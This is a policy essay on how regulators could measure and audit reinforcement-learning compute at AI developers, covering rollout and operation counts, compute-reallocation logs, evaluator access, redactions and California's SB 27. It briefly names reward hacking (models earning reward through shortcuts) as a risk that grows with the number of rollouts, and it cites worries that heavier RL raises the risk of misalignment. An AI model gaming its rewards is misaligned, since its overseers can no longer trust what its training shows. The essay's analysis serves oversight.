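A legislature could agree on a definition of RL and still be unable to tell whether developers were complying. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is an example. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that after two weeks the company resumed some RL on its newest models but kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Some people online suspected that companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell such a pause from one made for safety.

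凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August. Over the next week, according to OpenAI's own figures, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If each percentage refers to the group's own earlier allocation, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator who saw only the total would hardly have noticed that OpenAI had cut its most capable models' chips by more than half.

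### What to count

A regulator could measure RL by the number of operations, rollouts or environments used, or by the length of the tasks. These two hypothetical developers use the same amount of compute for RL on models with 100 billion parameters.

| | Developer A: maths questions | Developer B: coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 50 million | 500,000 |
| Tokens per rollout | 2,000 | 200,000 |
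| Actions per rollout | 1 | 300 |
| RL environments | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Operations | 8×10^22 | 8×10^22 |

Developer A does 100 times as much RL as Developer B measured by rollouts, and 50 times as much measured by environments, but B's tasks are 300 times as long. A cap on rollouts could stop A without affecting B, and a cap on task length could do the opposite.

The right quantity to count depends on the rule's purpose. Every rollout gives a model another chance to earn a reward for a shortcut, so the number of rollouts matters most for reward hacking. Task length matters most to Cohen and colleagues, who worry about agents that plan far ahead. Computing operations are the easiest to compare with existing thresholds, but the same number of operations can add a lot of capability early in an RL run and very little near the end.

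Environments are hard to count consistently. A software project with 1,000 known faults could count as one environment with 1,000 tasks or as 1,000 separate environments. Average task length is also a poor measure, because a developer that trains on 1,000 tasks of 500 actions and 99,000 tasks of one action averages only about six actions per task. Counting the rollouts above a certain length would avoid the problem with averages.

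### Counting the operations

For a model with N parameters, generating one token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the model generates G tokens and the developer trains on a fraction f of them:

RL compute = 2N × G + 6N × f × G

generation's share = 2 / (2 + 6f) = 1 / (1 + 3f)

Generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 2×10^23 operations. Training on every token takes another 6×10^23, so generation is 25% of the total. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the tokens, training takes 1.5×10^23 and generation is 57% of the total.

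Developers have good reason to train on only some of the tokens, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. On Bay and Yearick's maths problems, 44% of groups were like this. If a developer skipped the same share of groups, and attempts were of similar length, f would be 0.56 and generation would take 37% of the operations.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out the compute used to refer back to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of a rollout and could be large in Developer B's sessions. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters.

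The law would also have to say whether scoring and monitoring count. If a second model of the same size reads every token to score it, the total rises by 2N operations per token, from 8N to 10N when f is 1. According to 刘, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, which would add about 0.4N here. Counting monitoring towards a cap on RL would give developers a reason to monitor less.

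Generation's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip-hours, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. If they do a fifth as many operations per second during generation, then when f is 1, generation takes 25% of the operations but about 63% of the chip time. A regulator would have to choose one unit and use it for every developer.

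### What outsiders can see

Much of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use of a model. When a coding agent attempts a task during training, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer asks the agent to fix a bug. The difference is what the developer does with the output afterwards, and nobody can see that from a data centre's power use or a cloud company's bill. Pretraining is easier to recognise because it typically keeps a large group of closely connected chips busy for weeks.

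Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers do this for five leading developers, including rented capacity. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

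Current laws, however, set thresholds for each model rather than for a company's total, so a regulator has to know which of the company's jobs contributed to which model. Until Kaplan's disclosure in December, outsiders could only estimate whether most of the year's Claude models had passed 10^26 operations. California relies mainly on what companies disclose under SB 53 and gives government bodies powers to verify it. Ziosi et al. call this approach "trust but verify" in their Carnegie report.

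An inspector therefore needs company records to check either kind of rule. For a compute threshold, the inspector has to add up the compute used by the jobs that went into a model. For a limit on RL, the inspector also has to find out which of the model's outputs were used for training.

### Reading the workload records

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a four-step method for keeping and checking such records. Its purpose is to verify that companies have moved compute away from making models more capable.

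1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on what type of chip and for how many chip-hours. Depending on the job, the log also lists the model, the code and data, and whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100 chip. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
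3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor verifies it.

In their example, the company uses 64% of its compute for research and development on capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% produces answers that it gives customers and later uses for training. The rest is used to check for misuse and do other research, or goes unused because chips are idle.

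Dean and Larsen don't give RL its own category. They count rollouts as "internal inference", along with evaluations and employees' use of coding agents, while the training that follows would fall under research and development. If a developer trained on every token in its rollouts, a quarter of its RL operations would be in the first category and three-quarters in the second. An auditor could add the two parts together, because the log marks which outputs are used in training, and the entries for research jobs identify other jobs they started. One entry in the sample log is a job of 12,400 chip-hours that uses a set of RL environments. With one more label in the log, an auditor could use the same records to calculate a total for RL.

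Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The 6% figure is their own estimate, not the result of a trial audit.

If the 6% error is a share of a company's whole compute, it would be worth nearly $600 million for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, that would pay for about 4×10^26 operations, four times California's threshold. An audit that accurate could confirm that a company had cut its capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, the example Dean and Larsen use, but it could not rule out one more large training run.

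Their proposal also includes a spot check. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled 1%, the chance would be only 26%. Readers would also have to recognise the project as mislabelled from a short description, and Dean and Larsen accept that capabilities work has no precise definition.

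A model's total compute would be easier to audit than the amount of reinforcement learning used to train it. An auditor would still need to link computing jobs to the model, but wouldn't have to decide what each job was for or which technique it used.

### Published figures

Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are the company's own estimates, and neither shows how much compute went to RL. For example, an RL run that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could reasonably count as safety work.

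Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements, and expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. A series of figures would be more useful to a regulator than one week's, since a sudden fall in one category and a rise in another would show the regulator what to investigate. But a regulator couldn't use even a complete and accurate series to enforce a limit on RL unless RL had its own category.

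Companies also report some of this to investors. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal penalties, which makes these figures more credible than those in a blog post. Dean and Larsen want companies to report compute in their SB 53 frameworks first, then in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

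Financial auditors already have reasons to check how much a company spends on chips and cloud services, and those checks help to verify total compute. They have no similar reason to check whether a research job was pretraining or RL, because both are research costs. A regulator that wanted auditors to make this distinction would have to write a definition of RL and train people to apply it.

### Evaluators inside companies

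Someone with access to the company's systems can see much more. METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. It then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

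The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. A team with this kind of access could also ask how many tokens a model had generated and trained on during RL.

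The public saw much less of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

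A committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The company's concern about competitors is reasonable. A rival who knows a model's total compute can estimate roughly how much the developer spent on it. A breakdown by technique would also show which methods the developer thinks are worth the money, and the number and length of the developer's RL tasks would reveal even more. So a limit on RL requires developers to disclose more valuable secrets than a compute threshold does.

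Secrecy also has drawbacks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own views. They would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but not to get every difficult judgement right. Publishing evidence also lets competitors copy one another's safety practices, which helps because companies find it hard to share details privately. Cotra doubts that "verifying" is the right aim at the moment, because most of what companies say about safety is too imprecise to prove or disprove.

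A limit on RL could avoid some of that imprecision. Deciding how much AI has sped up research requires a lot of judgement, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Once a law has defined RL, counting the operations used for it requires less judgement. An evaluator could state publicly that the developer had stayed below the limit without publishing the number. A regulator with a legal right to the records could repeat the calculation in private.

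Such an arrangement needs a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would add embedded evaluators to California law. Checking a compute threshold would require less access, because evaluators could add up the hours of the jobs that went into a model without examining what the rewards were for.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. The legislature has yet to consider it. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

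SB 27 would also limit how much compute developers put into making their systems more capable. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set the caps, require developers to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risk, and delay or restrict a company's own use of models that automate AI research. Before doing any of this, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

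SB 27 sorts compute by purpose rather than by training technique. Suppose a company uses 30% of its compute for pretraining, 20% for RL and 10% for other experiments, for a research and development total of 60%. If the state capped that total at 40%, the company could cut pretraining to 10% and leave its RL unchanged. RL would then rise from a third of its research and development compute to half. If Kaplan is right that relying more on RL may increase the risk of misalignment, the cap could increase that risk, as he fears a limit on pretraining might.

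Sorting by purpose, though, would spare an inspector from deciding whether fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts is RL, because it is research and development either way. Distillation would also count as research and development. The difficult cases would be answers that a company generates for customers and later trains on. A rule could count any output used in training as research, based on the same information that Dean and Larsen want companies to log.

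Capping the share of compute spent on research also doesn't cap the amount. You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a company held to a 40% share could spend four times as much on research a year later. To keep the amount constant, the state would have to lower the share to 10% over the year, which the quarterly adjustments might allow. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because it uses fractional caps.

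Mowshowitz supports SB 27 and expects it could slow progress considerably. He would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the risk is worth taking. He also supports AB 1, which has fewer ways to limit what companies build.

There is some support for restricting research compute as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both researchers and the compute for their experiments:

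progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by AI as well as people. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, and concludes that this favours regulations that restrict such compute. If a company cut its research compute from 66% to 20% of its total compute and kept the same labour, the formula implies that its progress would fall to about 58% of the earlier rate. The real effect could be larger, because AIs that do research need compute too. Neither the formula nor SB 27 separates RL from other research, so a regulator could use both without knowing how much RL a company had done.

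### Rollouts at many sites

A developer can spread RL over several data centres more easily than pretraining. In ordinary pretraining, the chips exchange updates every few seconds, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. A site that only generates rollouts can download the latest parameters, work on its own for a while and send back the results.

DeepSeek used 512 attempts for each update of its first reasoning model. If each attempt had 10,000 tokens, the text for one update would take up roughly 20 megabytes. The model's parameters take longer to send. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can deliver in under three minutes. A developer could therefore generate the attempts in several countries and do all the training on them in one.

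If that developer trained on a quarter of the tokens, an inspector who visited only the training site would miss 57% of the RL operations. Within one country, a legislature could require the developer to report its compute at every site, including rented capacity, and inspectors could check the report against cloud bills. An international agreement would be harder to enforce because the sites might be in countries that don't share their records.

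Compute thresholds have the same problem when developers leave sites out of the total. But large pretraining runs are harder to spread across sites because they need fast connections, so inspecting the biggest clusters reveals more about pretraining than about RL.

### The cost for small developers

SB 27 puts little burden on small companies because it covers only five laboratories. A limit on RL might have to cover more companies, since a start-up can take an open model and use RL to make it much better at finding software vulnerabilities.

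Close inspection would be too expensive for most such companies. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks of evaluators' time, not counting the time of the Anthropic staff they interviewed. A company with twenty employees could hardly host a similar study every year. It would also have less data to compare and fewer people, which would make it harder to keep the roles of researcher, record-keeper and reviewer separate.

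A small developer could instead report the size of its model, the number of tokens it generated during RL and the number it trained on. Its training software processes all these tokens, so counting them should take very little work, and the developer could use the formula above to convert the counts into operations. The regulator could ask a few companies each year for the underlying logs.

A regulator could use cloud bills to exempt many companies even from that. Suppose the law applied to developers that used more than 10^24 operations for RL. At the H100 speed and price used earlier, $1 million buys about 7×10^23 operations. A company that rented all its chips at those rates and spent $1 million or less could not have exceeded the limit, even if it had used every operation for RL. The regulator would have to update the calculation as chips became faster or cheaper, and check whether the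 company also had its own chips.
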